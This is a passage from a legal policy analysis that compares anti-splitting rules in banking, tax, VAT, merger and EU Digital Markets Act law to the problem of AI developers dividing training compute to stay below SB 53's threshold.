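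The comparison is weaker about what the total means. The bank report is about the amount of cash, and four deposits of $3,000 are worth exactly as much as one of $12,000. Training compute also adds exactly, but the capability it stands for doesn't, because that depends on how well the models work together.

Mistakes also have more serious consequences with AI. If a bank wrongly adds separate deposits together, it files an unnecessary form. If an AI regulator wrongly treats five models as one, the developer might have to delay a product for outside testing. An automatic rule is therefore easiest to justify when it triggers only record-keeping or a short report.

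Splitting cash is much easier than splitting a model, so banking has more need of a separate offence for splitting. Ratzlaf needed a car and some time to split his cash, while a developer who divides one model into five gets parts that are each about 11 months behind.

Bank law also benefits from having the bank, rather than the customer, do the counting. The bank handles the cash, knows who owns the account, and usually gains little by helping to hide a deposit. Under SB 53, the developer counts its own compute and must meet any duties the total triggers. It knows how it trained all its models, so an aggregation rule limited to one company's models could work without an outsider doing the counting, provided that someone can check the figures.

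The case is harder when the companies are independent, such as when one firm combines models made by four specialist firms. Each specialist knows its own training compute, while a cloud company may see only the chips it rents out. The firm combining the models knows which ones work together but may not know how much compute went into them. The banks Ratzlaf visited also each saw only part of the pattern, but they shared a customer whose purpose explained it, and these companies may have no such customer. Reports from computing providers could supply some of the missing compute figures but could not show which models people later combine.

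The objection in *Ratzlaf* that ordinary people may not know the law is weaker for AI, because a company that spends $70 million on computing can afford a lawyer. But a lawyer can give clear advice only if the rule is clear, and "two or more models that work together" is much vaguer than "more than $10,000 in one day".

The seizure cases show the danger of relying on patterns, whatever role the law gives to a developer's purpose. A model trained with 9.5 × 10^25 operations looks as suspicious as a $9,500 deposit, but the developer may have run out of money or chips. A regulator should have to ask for an explanation and check it before imposing a penalty, and it shouldn't keep the fines. The 2019 reform also suggests a way to keep penalties proportionate. A developer who split a model but hid no danger could owe the missing reports, while one who split it to conceal dangerous test results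 could face much heavier punishment.

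## What tax law teaches about artificial steps and split businesses

In a structuring case, the prosecutor has to prove why the customer divided her cash. Tax courts deal with similar behaviour, but they often look at what an arrangement did instead of why someone chose it. They can ignore a step that achieves nothing except a tax saving, or treat several steps as one. The UK also has a rule for owners who divide a business to stay below a threshold. These methods would work fairly well against a developer who passes one model through several companies, but much less well against a developer who sells five separate models as one product.

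### Gregory v. Helvering

Evelyn Gregory owned all the shares in a company called United Mortgage, which owned 1,000 shares in another company, Monitor Securities. In 1928 she wanted to sell the Monitor shares and keep the money. If United had simply handed them to her, they would have counted as a dividend and she would have owed much more tax. She took a longer route:

1. On 18 September she set up a new company, Averill.
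2. Three days later, United transferred the Monitor shares to Averill, which issued all its own shares to her.
3. On 24 September she dissolved Averill and received the Monitor shares. She immediately sold them for $133,333.33.

After deducting a share of her original costs, she reported a capital gain of $76,007.88. The tax statute exempted shares received in a "reorganization". Her steps exactly fitted the statute's definition of that term, which included a transfer of assets between two companies with the same controlling owner.

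The US Supreme Court ruled against her in 1935. Justice Sutherland accepted that people may reduce their taxes by lawful means, and that her motive wouldn't have mattered if she had really reorganised a business. But he concluded that what she had done wasn't "the thing which the statute intended", because Congress meant the reorganisation of a company's business, and Averill lasted six days and never did any business. She therefore owed tax as if United had paid her a dividend.

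An AI regulator could use the same reasoning against a shell company. Suppose a developer transfers a half-trained model to a subsidiary with no staff or chips, so that the rest of the training counts as the subsidiary's. A court that followed *Gregory* could ignore the subsidiary and find that the parent did all the training. SB 53 would then add the two stages together. But a regulator can't be sure that a court would apply a tax doctrine to a safety law, so a legislature that wants this result should write it into the statute.

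The reasoning doesn't help with separate models. If the company from the earlier examples put its five models in five subsidiaries and a court ignored the subsidiaries, SB 53 still wouldn't cover the company.

### Three tests for combining steps

US courts developed *Gregory* into the step-transaction doctrine. The Tax Adviser's *Step transaction doctrine* quotes the Tax Court's explanation, in which a taxpayer wants to get from A to D and stops at B and C only to change the tax. The court can ignore or rearrange the stops.

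Courts have three tests for deciding when to treat separate steps as one transaction, and the tests can give different results. Suppose two companies, North and South, have the same owner. In March, North trains a model with 6 × 10^25 operations and sells it to South. In September, South trains it with another 6 × 10^25. The owner planned a model of 1.2 × 10^26 from the start, but South never signed anything that obliged it to continue training, and the March model was good enough to sell by itself.

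- Binding commitment: when the parties took the first step, were they legally bound to take the second? South wasn't, so the two stages stay separate.
- End result: were both steps part of a plan to reach a particular result? They were, so the court combines them and the total is 1.2 × 10^26.
- Mutual interdependence: would the first step have been pointless without the second? It wouldn't, because North could have sold the March model to customers, so the stages stay separate.

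Small changes in the facts would change the answers. The interdependence test would also combine the stages if the March model had been a half-finished file that nobody could use. The binding-commitment test would also combine them if South had signed a contract in March to finish the training.

The binding-commitment test is the most predictable, but it is also the easiest to evade because companies with the same owner don't need a contract to cooperate. Courts have seldom used it, according to The Tax Adviser. The end-result test would catch more AI developers, but a regulator would need evidence of the original plan. The interdependence test relies on facts that are easier to check, such as whether anyone bought or used the March model.

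Courts also consider how much time passed between the steps, according to the tax law firm Wood LLP. A long gap makes the steps look more independent. But waiting puts an AI developer at a disadvantage, because if efficiency improves sixfold a year, the compute needed for a given capability falls by about 59% in six months.

Two tax cases show how much it matters whether the parts of a transaction can stand alone. In *William R. Klauer et al. v. Commissioner*, the IRS argued that sales of three parcels of land to a conservation group were interdependent, and that the owners should lose their charitable deductions. Judge Chiechi allowed the deductions because the group could buy any of the parcels without the others, depending on how much money Congress provided. In a case that Tax Notes reproduces, a company claimed a loss of about $2.4 million on what it called a sale of its subsidiary Weston's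 assets. The IRS said the company had really liquidated Weston, which would rule out the loss. A district court combined the steps and agreed with the IRS.

A developer could argue, by analogy with *Klauer*, that its models are separate because customers can buy each one alone. A regulator should check whether any customers do, since a developer that only wants to sell the models as a set can easily offer each one alone at an unattractive price.

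The doctrine has a deeper limitation when a company splits its training across models. Gregory ended up with the money from the Monitor shares, just as she would have without the extra steps, so the court could tax her as if she had never taken them. North and South also end up with the same model that one company would have trained. But the five-model company ends up with models that are each about 11 months behind the single large one, and a court can't impose duties for a large model that nobody trained.

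### The economic-substance test

In 2010 Congress wrote a related doctrine into the tax code as section 7701(o), which govinfo, the government's online library of official documents, reproduces. Where the doctrine is "relevant", a transaction has economic substance only if it passes both parts of a test:

- The transaction changes the taxpayer's economic position in a meaningful way, apart from its effect on federal income tax.
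- The taxpayer has a substantial purpose for it, again apart from federal income tax.

A taxpayer keeps the tax benefit only if the transaction made a real change to the taxpayer's position and also had a purpose other than saving tax.

The statute also lets a taxpayer rely on expected profit only if that profit is substantial compared with the expected tax benefit. Congress set no exact ratio, but a company that expects to earn $50,000 from a scheme that saves it $10 million in tax would be very unlikely to meet this standard.

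That comparison would help an AI regulator weigh a developer's business reasons for splitting a model. If splitting avoids $8 million in compliance costs and saves $100,000 in computing, the computing savings don't explain the decision. The five-model product could pass, because with many users it might well save more in running costs than in compliance costs.

A taxpayer who fails the test owes a penalty of 20% of the unpaid tax, or 40% if the tax return didn't adequately disclose the relevant facts, according to the U.S. Government Publishing Office's *United States Code, 2021 Edition* (2021). For most other mistakes, a taxpayer can avoid the penalty by showing reasonable cause and good faith, but Congress removed that defence for transactions that fail this test. A company that underpaid by $10 million would owe an extra $2 million with disclosure or $4 million without it, even if good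 lawyers had approved the transaction.

### When the test is relevant

Section 7701(o) doesn't define "relevant". Courts must decide the question as if Congress had never passed the section, so they have to look to decades of earlier cases.

In *Patel v. Commissioner*, the US Tax Court held in November 2025 that courts must decide whether the economic substance doctrine is relevant separately from applying its two-part test. It therefore looked first at how earlier courts had applied the doctrine to similar tax benefits. Tax Controversy 360's *Tax Court confirms codified economic substance doctrine requires threshold relevancy determination* (2025) reports that the court upheld the 40% penalty, and that disclosure reduces the penalty only if the taxpayer makes it when filing the return. Another Tax Court judge had postponed deciding the same issues in *Royalty Management* and returned to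 them after *Patel*, according to the blog Federal Tax Procedure (2026).

The Tenth Circuit, a federal appeals court, took a broader view in *Liberty Global, Inc. v. United States of America* (April 2026). In December 2018, a telecoms company carried out four steps in four days under the name Project Soy. The first three rearranged its Belgian subsidiaries so that one of them had $4.8 billion of earnings on paper. In the fourth, the company sold its stake in that subsidiary to its British parent. The company used these paper earnings to treat a $2.4 billion gain as a dividend and deduct the whole amount. It sued for a refund of nearly $110 million.

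Liberty Global admitted that the first three steps hadn't meaningfully changed its economic position and had no substantial purpose apart from tax. It argued that the economic substance doctrine wasn't relevant, because each step complied with the tax code and some were ordinary business choices, such as how to organise a company. The court rejected this argument by two votes to one. It judged the four steps together because the statute defines a transaction to include a series of transactions. It held that the doctrine is relevant when a taxpayer uses the code mechanically to get a benefit Congress didn't intend. It reasoned that companies could otherwise protect any scheme by adding a few ordinary steps.

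An AI law that exempted ordinary practices such as routing would create the same risk, because a developer could add a router to almost any group of models. The exemption should therefore depend on the whole arrangement.

The case also shows why governments want a general rule as well as specific ones. The Treasury had issued a regulation that closed the loophole Liberty Global had used, but the district court held the regulation invalid because the Treasury hadn't first published it for comment. The scheme still failed under the economic-substance doctrine, which is a general rule.

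Judge Eid dissented, and dissented again in August, when the full Tenth Circuit refused to rehear the case (*Liberty Global, Inc. v. United States*, 2026). In the second dissent, which two other judges joined, she argued that the majority's approach leaves too much to courts and the government, and that "relevant" should require a real preliminary decision based on earlier cases, as in *Patel*. She seems right that the word should have some effect, and what Congress "intended" can be very unclear in a technical statute. Someone drafting AI rules could avoid this dispute by listing the arrangements a test applies to.

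### The UK's and Canada's general rules

The UK and Canada both have a general anti-abuse rule, which can cancel a tax advantage even if the taxpayer followed every specific provision.

The UK's rule, in the Finance Act 2013, applies only if a tax advantage was the main purpose, or one of the main purposes, of an arrangement. HM Revenue and Customs (HMRC), the UK tax authority, must then show that the arrangement "cannot reasonably be regarded as a reasonable course of action". Lawyers call this the double reasonableness test. The taxpayer wins if a reasonable person could think the arrangement was reasonable, even if the tribunal itself disagrees. The Act lists signs of abuse, including contrived or abnormal steps and an intention to exploit shortcomings in the law.

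Before HMRC can use the rule, it must normally get an opinion on the arrangement from three members of an independent advisory panel with experience of tax and business. HMRC doesn't have to follow the opinion, but a court or tribunal must take it into account. In its first published opinion, in 2017, the panel found that a scheme for rewarding employees with gold bullion was not a reasonable course of action.

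Canada's rule, section 245 of the Income Tax Act, applies only if there is a tax benefit, a transaction with a sufficient tax purpose, and a misuse or abuse of the tax provisions. Parliament tightened the rule in June 2024, mostly with effect from the start of that year. Before then, a transaction was safe if its primary purpose was something other than tax. Now the purpose requirement is met if obtaining the tax benefit was one of the main purposes. A significant lack of economic substance is an important sign of abuse, but the court must still consider what Parliament meant the provisions to achieve.

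| | UK | Canada since 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose needed | Tax advantage was a main purpose | Tax benefit was a main purpose |
| Test for abuse | Nobody could reasonably regard the arrangement as reasonable | Arrangement defeats the purpose of the tax provisions |
| Who must show abuse | HMRC | The government |
| Outside panel | Yes, but its opinion isn't binding | Not required by the Act |
| Penalty | 60% of the tax advantage, unless the taxpayer corrects it before referral | 25% of the tax benefit, unless the taxpayer disclosed the transaction |

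If an AI law had either rule, the North and South arrangement would probably fail, because its owner moved a model between two companies only to keep each one's compute below 10^26. The five-model company would probably win under the UK test even if avoiding SB 53 was one of its main purposes, because many businesses reasonably choose several cheap models over an expensive one. The result under the Canadian test is harder to predict. The company's lower running costs would count in its favour, but a court could still decide that the arrangement defeated the legislature's purpose.

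That purpose is hard to identify in SB 53. The legislature may have meant to exempt five models that are each 11 months behind the frontier, or it may have meant to cover them when taken together.

### The objection from legal certainty

The main objection to general rules is that people can't tell in advance what the law allows. The American Forest & Paper Association, a trade group, made this argument in support of a rehearing, according to Crowell & Moring's *Amici Rally Behind Liberty Global*. It said that companies relying in good faith on the words of the tax code can't predict when a court will recharacterise their transactions, and face no-fault penalties without fair notice.

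This is a serious point, but Liberty Global is a poor example of it, because its advisers had warned executives that the Treasury could close the loophole retroactively, and the company finished Project Soy anyway. An AI developer with five useful models and a real saving in running costs would have a much stronger complaint.

Each country has tried to answer the objection in a different way. The UK sides with the taxpayer where people could reasonably disagree, and it consults outside experts. Canada removes the penalty if the taxpayer discloses the transaction, or if the transaction closely matches one that official guidance or a court had approved. The US only halves its penalty when the taxpayer discloses, which is less generous to someone who acted in good faith.

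As another safeguard, the IRS used to require its examiners to get an executive's approval before using the economic-substance doctrine. It dropped the requirement in 2022 (Hodes and Silva, 2026, *Codified Economic Substance*). A legislature writing AI rules that considers such a check important should put it in the statute so that the agency can't remove it.

An advisory panel seems especially suitable for AI, because judges are unlikely to know whether it is normal to train five models on different data and connect them with a router. Engineers do know, and their published opinions would give other developers some idea of what to expect. But it would be difficult to find people with current experience who don't work for the developer or one of its competitors.

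### Dividing a business to avoid VAT

The UK's general anti-abuse rule doesn't cover VAT, which has its own rule against dividing a business to stay below the £90,000 registration threshold.

Suppose a married couple run a pub. He owns the bar, which sells £80,000 of drinks a year, and she owns the kitchen, which sells £60,000 of food. Neither business has to register for VAT, but a single business with their combined sales of £140,000 would have to, and could owe up to about £23,300 a year.

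HMRC can combine the two by issuing a notice of direction. Its internal manual, HMRC's *VAT Single Entity and Disaggregation*, lists three legal conditions:

- Each person who receives the notice makes taxable sales, or has made them.
- Those sales form part of wider activities that the person carries on, or used to carry on, with others.
- The activities taken together would require VAT registration.

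The separation must also be artificial. To decide this, HMRC has to consider how closely financial, economic and organisational links bind the owners to each other. HMRC's *Statement of Practice 4 (1983)*, which describes the law as Parliament amended it in 1997, gives examples of each kind:

| Link | Examples | The couple's pub |
|---|---|---|
| Financial | One part supports another, or they share an interest in the proceeds | The bar pays the kitchen's bills in a bad month |
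| Economic | The parts serve the same customers or have the same economic aim | Drinkers order food, and diners order drinks |
| Organisational | The parts share managers, employees, premises or equipment | The same staff serve both |

HMRC would probably treat this pub as one business, since customers think they are buying everything from the pub. The result could be different if an independent caterer rented the kitchen under a genuine franchise, hired her own staff and kept her own profits. HMRC says in its statement that it won't normally regard a real "shop within a shop" as artificial.

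Other examples are closer to splitting up AI development. HMRC is suspicious when owners divide something that customers usually buy as a single item, such as a bed and breakfast where one business provides the bed and another provides the breakfast. It also looks at companies under one person's control that sell the same thing in different places. A parent company with five subsidiaries that each train one part of a product would resemble both cases.

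Parliament originally required HMRC's predecessor to show that avoiding registration was one of the main reasons for the separation. According to HMRC's statement, owners could offer legitimate-sounding reasons that were secondary to the real one, and the practice remained widespread. In 1997 Parliament repealed the requirement and told officials to consider the links between the businesses instead. The rule is still meant to stop avoidance, but officials no longer have to prove the owners' motives. The failure of the original rule is a good argument against relying only on a purpose test in an AI law.

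### Whether the direction applies to the past

A direction takes effect on the day HMRC issues it or on a later date stated in the direction. If the couple's direction takes effect on 1 June, they must account for VAT from that day but owe no VAT on earlier sales. The rule also introduced no new penalty.

This protection applies only if the businesses were really separate. According to Tax Adviser magazine, HMRC's power is limited to current and future dates only if the owners carried out the split correctly. VATupdate (2024) lists separate bank accounts, accounting records and marketing among the signs of a legitimate split, and warns that HMRC may register the business retrospectively if the split is not legitimate. If the couple had one bank account and one set of books, HMRC could say that there was only ever one business, which should have registered years ago.

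The owners can appeal against a direction, but the tribunal considers only whether HMRC could reasonably have been satisfied that there were grounds for combining the businesses. Charles John Caton's case, covered in VATupdate's *Disaggregation the Caton case* (2019), is one dispute over an artificial split that reached a tribunal.

HMRC decides on a structure only once it exists and won't advise owners on a proposed one. That is tolerable for a pub, which can register for VAT the following month. It would be a bad policy for an AI regulator, because a developer can't cheaply retrain its models after learning that the regulator counts them together.

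### How well the VAT rule would fit AI

The VAT rule is a good model for deciding whether to treat several companies as one developer. If five subsidiaries share engineers, chips and training data, and one of them pays the others' bills, those links show that they are one developer in practice. Unlike SB 53's affiliate test, this approach could also cover companies that have different owners but operate as one.

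HMRC's three links are a poor test for deciding which AI models to combine. Almost all of a company's models share managers, staff and equipment and contribute to the same profits, so a regulator applying the test would have to combine a customer-service model with an unrelated protein-design model just because one company trained both. HMRC doesn't face this problem because once it has decided that the bar and the kitchen are one business, it only has to add their sales together and check the total against the VAT threshold.

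A threshold for a company's total yearly training compute would work the same way, once the regulator had used the links to identify the company. A law with a threshold for each model would need another test, based on how the models work together.

A direction that applies only to the future would be fairer to developers who made an honest mistake, and it would make a somewhat vague test easier to accept. But a developer who split its models deliberately would have no duties until the regulator noticed. The government loses some VAT when HMRC is slow to find a divided pub, but an AI developer may have already published its models' weights by the time a regulator acts, and a direction can't recall the copies.

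## What merger and platform law teach about adding parts together

HMRC can combine the parts of a business only after its owners have divided it. Merger authorities try to act earlier, because two companies are hard to separate once they have combined their staff and factories. Companies therefore have to report large deals before completing them, which gives them a reason to divide a large deal into small ones. The EU's Digital Markets Act, which regulates the biggest online platforms, gives companies the same reason to divide their services. In both fields, regulators have mostly relied on rules that define in advance which parts count as one, and have seldom had to prove that a company meant to avoid the law.

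### Two sales eighteen months apart

The EU decides which mergers to review mainly by turnover, or yearly sales. Under the Council of the European Union's *EC Merger Regulation* (2004), the companies in a deal must notify the European Commission and wait for its approval if both of these are true:

- Their combined worldwide turnover is above €5 billion.
- At least two of them each have EU turnover above €250 million.

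An exception covers companies that each make more than two-thirds of their EU sales in the same country. A second test, with lower sales thresholds, applies to deals between companies with substantial sales in at least three countries. Deals that meet neither test may still need approval from national authorities.

When a company sells only part of its business, only the turnover of that part counts on the seller's side. A seller could therefore keep a large sale under the threshold by splitting it into two stages. Article 5(2) prevents this by treating two or more such sales between the same parties within two years as one deal made on the date of the last sale.

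Suppose a buyer has worldwide turnover of €6 billion, including €2 billion in the EU. It buys another company's paint division in January 2025 and the same company's glue division in July 2026. Each division sells €150 million a year, half in France and half in Germany.

| | Paint division alone | Glue division alone | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Combined worldwide turnover | €6.15 billion | €6.15 billion | €6.3 billion |
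| EU turnover of the business sold | €150 million | €150 million | €300 million |
| Must the buyer notify the Commission? | No | No | Yes |

The buyer must notify the Commission before it completes the glue purchase, and the Commission reviews the two purchases as one. Nobody has to show that the parties split the sale on purpose, and it doesn't matter that paint and glue are different businesses. But a buyer can easily avoid the rule by waiting. If this buyer had waited until February 2027, neither purchase would have needed the Commission's approval.

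Waiting would hurt an AI developer much more. Suppose a law added up the compute of all the models a developer trained within two years, and the five-model company wanted to stay below 10^26 operations. It could train three models with 3 × 10^25 operations each, but would have to wait two years to train the other two. By then the first three would be badly out of date.

The buyer did nothing wrong by completing the paint purchase without notifying the Commission, because the combined deal didn't yet exist. An AI law could likewise start duties for all five models when the total crosses the threshold. This would be as fair to developers as HMRC's forward-looking directions, but wouldn't depend on a regulator noticing the split.

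### Counting the whole group

Article 5(4) stops a buyer from avoiding the turnover test by using a small subsidiary. It adds the turnover of the company making the deal to that of its parents, its sister companies and any business in which it has one of these, directly or indirectly:

- more than half of the capital or business assets;
- the power to exercise more than half of the voting rights;
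- the power to appoint more than half of the board;
- the right to manage the business's affairs.

If the buyer in the example had set up a new company with no sales to buy the paint division, the buyer's turnover would still have been €6 billion.

This list would settle whether to count an investor that holds 30% of a lab and supplies all its chips, which SB 53 leaves open. The investor wouldn't count unless it also had, say, the right to appoint most of the board, even though it might have a lot of influence without that right. The regulation uses a broader idea, "decisive influence", to decide whether a merger has happened, and this influence can come from contracts as well as shares. The Digital Markets Act uses the same idea to decide which companies belong to one group.

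### Deals that depend on each other

The two-year rule covers only sales of parts of a business between the same parties. Other deals can count as one if they are closely connected, which according to the regulation's recitals includes deals "linked by condition". Under its *Commission Consolidated Jurisdictional Notice* (2008), the European Commission asks whether the parties would have made one deal without the other, and whether the same buyer ends up in control. If the contracts don't make each deal conditional on the other, the Commission can still infer a link from the economic facts, such as the parties signing both contracts at once.

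US officials take much the same approach. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC, 2008) advised a lawyer by email to treat two agreements as one transaction because each was conditional on the other. In a later exchange (FTC, 2023), a buyer planned to acquire half of two companies from the same seller, under separate agreements that would close a few months apart and did not depend on each other. The official replied that whether the agreements depended on each other was only one factor, that another was whether the parties had negotiated them at the same time, and that the parties would have to decide for themselves whether the agreements were one transaction.

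These tests resemble the interdependence test in US tax law, and an AI regulator could use them in the same way. But a developer would often have to guess the answer, as the buyer did in 2023.

### The American rule against avoidance devices

In the US, the Hart-Scott-Rodino (HSR) Act requires companies to report deals above a certain value and wait before completing them. The FTC adjusts the basic $50 million threshold every year. Under a general rule against avoidance, reproduced in the FTC's *§ 801.90* (2010), officials disregard any transaction or device used "for the purpose of avoiding the obligation" to comply, and apply the Act to the substance of the deal.

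In one of the rule's official examples, the owner of twenty hardware stores, each in its own company, agrees to sell them all to one buyer. The parties sign five contracts for four stores each, at $12 million a contract, and complete them on five successive days. Each contract is below the threshold, but because the parties appear to have used five contracts to avoid the Act, the FTC would treat them as a single $60 million sale.

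The agencies have used the rule only occasionally. *When Is a Transaction That Avoids HSR a Transaction for Avoidance* (2026), an article by the law firm HSF Kramer, describes the main cases. In the late 1980s, some investors had investment banks buy shares for them, with options to transfer the shares later, so that neither the investor nor the bank held enough to report. One investor, Donald Trump, agreed to pay $750,000.

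Beazer, a British construction company, used a partnership in a similar way. In 1987 it bought $14.8 million of shares in Koppers, an American company, just below the $15 million threshold at the time. A partnership it had formed with two financial institutions then bought more. Beazer later took over Koppers and bought the institutions' shares under an arrangement they had negotiated in advance. It paid a $760,000 penalty in 1992.

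### Canon and Toshiba Medical Systems

A larger case began in March 2016, when Toshiba was in financial trouble and agreed to sell Toshiba Medical Systems to Canon. Toshiba needed the money before its financial year ended on 31 March, but merger authorities couldn't have reviewed the deal by then. The companies took a longer route:

1. Toshiba divided the ownership of the medical company into 20 voting shares, one non-voting share, and options to acquire about 135 million ordinary shares.
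2. Canon paid $6.1 billion for the non-voting share and the options.
3. A new company, MS Holding, bought the voting shares for about $900.
4. Canon notified the authorities and waited for approval.
5. In December 2016, after it had approval, Canon used the options and took control.
6. Toshiba Medical Systems bought back MS Holding's shares at a price fixed in advance.

On paper, neither purchase in March was reportable. MS Holding had bought the company for a nominal sum, and Canon had bought a non-voting share. But of the two buyers, only Canon stood to gain or lose from how the business performed, and Toshiba had already received the full price.

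The US authorities sued Canon and Toshiba in June 2019. The companies settled the same day for $2.5 million each and agreed to set up compliance programmes, so no American court decided whether the scheme broke the rule. The European Commission fined Canon €28 million that month, and the EU's General Court upheld the fine in 2022.

The two authorities reached similar results by different methods. The American case depended on the companies' purpose. The Commission instead treated the March and December steps as parts of one merger, and found that Canon had started to carry it out before getting approval. It didn't need a rule against avoidance to do this, which suggests that a well-drafted definition can prevent much of what an anti-circumvention clause is meant to prevent.

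The penalties were small, though. The companies paid $5 million in the US, less than 0.1% of the price, and Toshiba got its money on time. Companies may still think paying before review is worth the risk. In November 2025 the FTC warned the drug company Novo Nordisk that its proposed purchase of Metsera seemed to resemble Canon's, because Novo Nordisk would have paid $6 billion before any review. Pfizer bought Metsera instead.

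### When a business reason is not enough

Toshiba had a real business reason for its structure, since it needed cash to avoid bankruptcy. An FTC post about the case explains that this was no defence, because officials ask whether the benefit that motivated the structure came from avoiding or delaying the filing. Toshiba's did, because it could get the money in March only by postponing the review. The rule doesn't apply if companies choose a structure for an unrelated tax benefit and it happens to delay a filing.

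This distinction would help an AI regulator assess a developer's explanation for training five models. If the developer wanted lower running costs, it would get that benefit with or without a safety law. If it wanted to release the product a month earlier, and could do so only by skipping outside testing, the benefit would come from avoiding the law. A developer that said it needed to reach the market quickly would then be giving the same reason as Toshiba, even though it sounds like an ordinary business reason.

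HSF Kramer argues that the rule can't depend on that question alone. It points out that companies are allowed to price a deal just below the threshold on purpose. It thinks they may also choose a permanent ownership structure because it needs no filing, as long as they don't plan to change it later. In its view, signs of avoidance include one party acting as another's agent, paying the full price before approval, and ownership changing hands again afterwards. It concludes that the rule shouldn't automatically cover AI deals such as Nvidia's $20 billion licensing and hiring arrangement with the chip company Groq, which two US senators have questioned.

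The FTC lets a buyer keep its purchase below the threshold to avoid a review, because the substance of the deal is still a small purchase. By the same logic, a developer could stop training a single model at 9.9 × 10^25 operations solely to avoid SB 53. That seems right, since the legislature chose not to regulate models of that size.

A rule copied from the American one would therefore have the same limit as the tax doctrines when a developer builds several smaller models instead of one large one. The twenty stores were one chain before and after the sale, but five models below the threshold were never one large model, so the law would first have to specify when several models count as one.

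### Illumina, Grail and deals below every threshold

Adding parts together doesn't help with an important deal when the company being bought has little turnover. In 2020 Illumina, an American maker of gene-sequencing machines, agreed to pay about $8 billion for Grail, which was developing a blood test for cancer. Grail had no sales in the EU, so the companies didn't have to notify the Commission or any member state.

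The Merger Regulation lets a member state refer a deal below the EU thresholds to the Commission if the deal threatens competition in that state. The Commission had encouraged states to use this power more widely, and France referred the Grail deal even though French merger law didn't cover it. Several other countries joined the request. The Commission blocked the deal in 2022, and in 2023 fined Illumina €432 million for completing it without approval.

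The EU Court of Justice ruled in September 2024 that the Commission should not have accepted the case, because a state with its own merger law can't refer a deal that it has no power to review under that law. The court reasoned that companies rely on thresholds to know in advance whether they need approval. If the thresholds miss important deals, the legislature can change them, but the Commission can't extend its own powers. The Commission withdrew its decisions, including the fine. By then Illumina had separated from Grail.

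Several EU states, including Italy, Denmark, Ireland and Sweden, let their authorities "call in" a deal below the normal thresholds. Italy's authority can do this up to six months after a deal closes if it sees a risk to competition and the companies are large enough, for instance with combined worldwide turnover above €5 billion. A state that calls in a deal under its own law can then refer it to the Commission. Italy did this in 2024 with Nvidia's purchase of the software company Run:ai, and the Commission approved the deal.

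A regulator that tried to extend an AI law to a group of models that are each below the threshold would face the objection that defeated the Commission. California's attorney general could argue that a five-model product is one "model" under SB 53, but a court might well rule that companies are entitled to rely on the threshold. A legislature that wants regulators to have this power should grant it explicitly, as the EU did with designation under its AI Act.

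A rule against splitting could also set a deadline, as Italy does for mergers. If a developer heard nothing within, say, six months of releasing a product, it would know that the regulator could no longer count the models together. The EU's designation power has no such limit. But a deadline makes less sense for AI than for mergers, because somebody may find a dangerous way to combine the models a year after their release.

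### Article 13 of the Digital Markets Act

The European Union's *Digital Markets Act* (2022), which is in force, contains the closest existing model for an AI clause. The Act imposes duties on "gatekeepers", large companies that other businesses depend on to reach customers. A gatekeeper must provide at least one "core platform service", such as an app store, search engine, social network or web browser. The Act presumes that a company is a gatekeeper if it meets these thresholds:

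- Its EU turnover was at least €7.5 billion in each of the last three years, or its average market value was at least €75 billion in the last year, and it provides the same core platform service in at least three member states.
- That service has at least 45 million monthly users and 10,000 yearly business users in the EU.
- The service reached those user numbers in each of the last three years.

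The user thresholds apply to each service, so a company might try to stay under them by dividing one service into two. Article 13 bans this. Its wording has six elements that matter to a drafter:

- It applies to any company that provides a core platform service, whether or not the Commission has designated it. "Company" includes the whole group under common control.
- The company may not "segment, divide, subdivide, fragment or split" its services.
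- The ban covers contractual, commercial and technical methods, "or any other means".
- It applies only if the company acts in order to get around the numerical thresholds.
- If a company does this, the Commission can designate it as a gatekeeper anyway.
- If the Commission suspects splitting, it can demand any information it needs to find out.

Suppose a shopping platform with 60 million monthly users in the EU splits into a clothing app and an electronics app. Each app has 40 million users, below the 45 million threshold, and 20 million people use both. If the company split the platform to avoid the Act, the Commission could treat the two apps as one service and designate the company.

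The Commission would count 60 million users, not 80 million, because an annex to the Act counts each person once per service. An AI rule would similarly need to count shared training once. Suppose a developer trains a base model with 4 × 10^25 operations and makes five specialists from it, using another 10^25 for each. Each specialist took 5 × 10^25 in total, so adding the five totals gives 2.5 × 10^26. But the developer used only 9 × 10^25, because it trained the base once. A rule that counted the base five times would wrongly put the developer above a threshold of 10^26.

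Article 13 of the EU's Digital Markets Act lets the Commission undo a split, but the Act doesn't list splitting among the offences that can lead to a fine. The Commission can fine gatekeepers up to 10% of worldwide turnover for breaking their main duties. A company that only split its services would risk a fine of at most 1%, for failing to notify the Commission that it had met the thresholds or for giving false information. The power to undo a split may be enough if the main aim is to bring the company under the law. But a company that expects the Commission to take a year to notice has little to lose by trying.

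Companies can also rebut the presumption that a service above the thresholds makes them a gatekeeper. The European Commission's *Commission finds Apple Ads and Apple Maps should not be designated* (2026) reported that Apple had done so for both services, partly because relatively few people in the EU use Apple Maps. A similar procedure would make an AI aggregation rule less harsh. If the rule combined a company's billing, technical support and translation models, the company could show that together they can't do anything dangerous.

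### One App Store or five

In July 2023, Apple notified the European Commission that its iPhone app store, operating system (iOS), web browser and messaging service met the thresholds. It argued that the versions for its other devices were separate services that didn't meet them. The Commission's *Cases DMA.100013 Apple* (2023), adopted that September, sets out the arguments and the decision on what counted as one service.

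| Service | How many services Apple counted | How many the Commission counted | The Commission's main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| App Store | Five (iPhone, iPad, Mac, Apple TV, Apple Watch) | One | It distributes apps on every device |
| Safari browser | Three (iPhone, iPad, Mac) | One | It gives access to web content on every device |
| Operating systems | Five | Five | Each exists to control a particular kind of device |

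Under the Act's annex, services in the same category are separate if consumers or business users use them for different purposes. Apple argued that its five app stores served different purposes because people visited some more often than others and downloaded different kinds of app from each. It also said that the stores had different catalogues, layouts and search results, and that developers adapted their apps to each device. Apple said it used common contracts for all five only because that was efficient.

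The Commission accepted that many of these differences existed, but attributed most of them to the devices. People want different apps for a watch than for a Mac, but in both cases they use a store to get them, and developers use it to reach customers. The Commission also cited how Apple ran the business. Developers followed the same review guidelines and managed their apps with the same tool, customers used one account on all their devices, and a single purchase could cover an app on all of them.

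Apple made similar arguments about Safari. It pointed out that people browse different things on a phone and a laptop, and that some features, such as a sidebar, were missing on the iPhone. The Commission replied that the main functions were the same everywhere and that Safari synchronised passwords and bookmarks across devices. It also quoted Apple's website, which advertised the browser as "Same Safari. Different device."

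Apple did better with its operating systems. In July 2023 the Commission's preliminary view was that the iPhone and iPad systems were one service, but it changed its mind after Apple submitted evidence that included a list of 30 functions available on only one of the two. The Act defines an operating system as software that controls the basic functions of hardware or software, so the type of device affects what the system is for, whereas the definition of an app store doesn't refer to a device.

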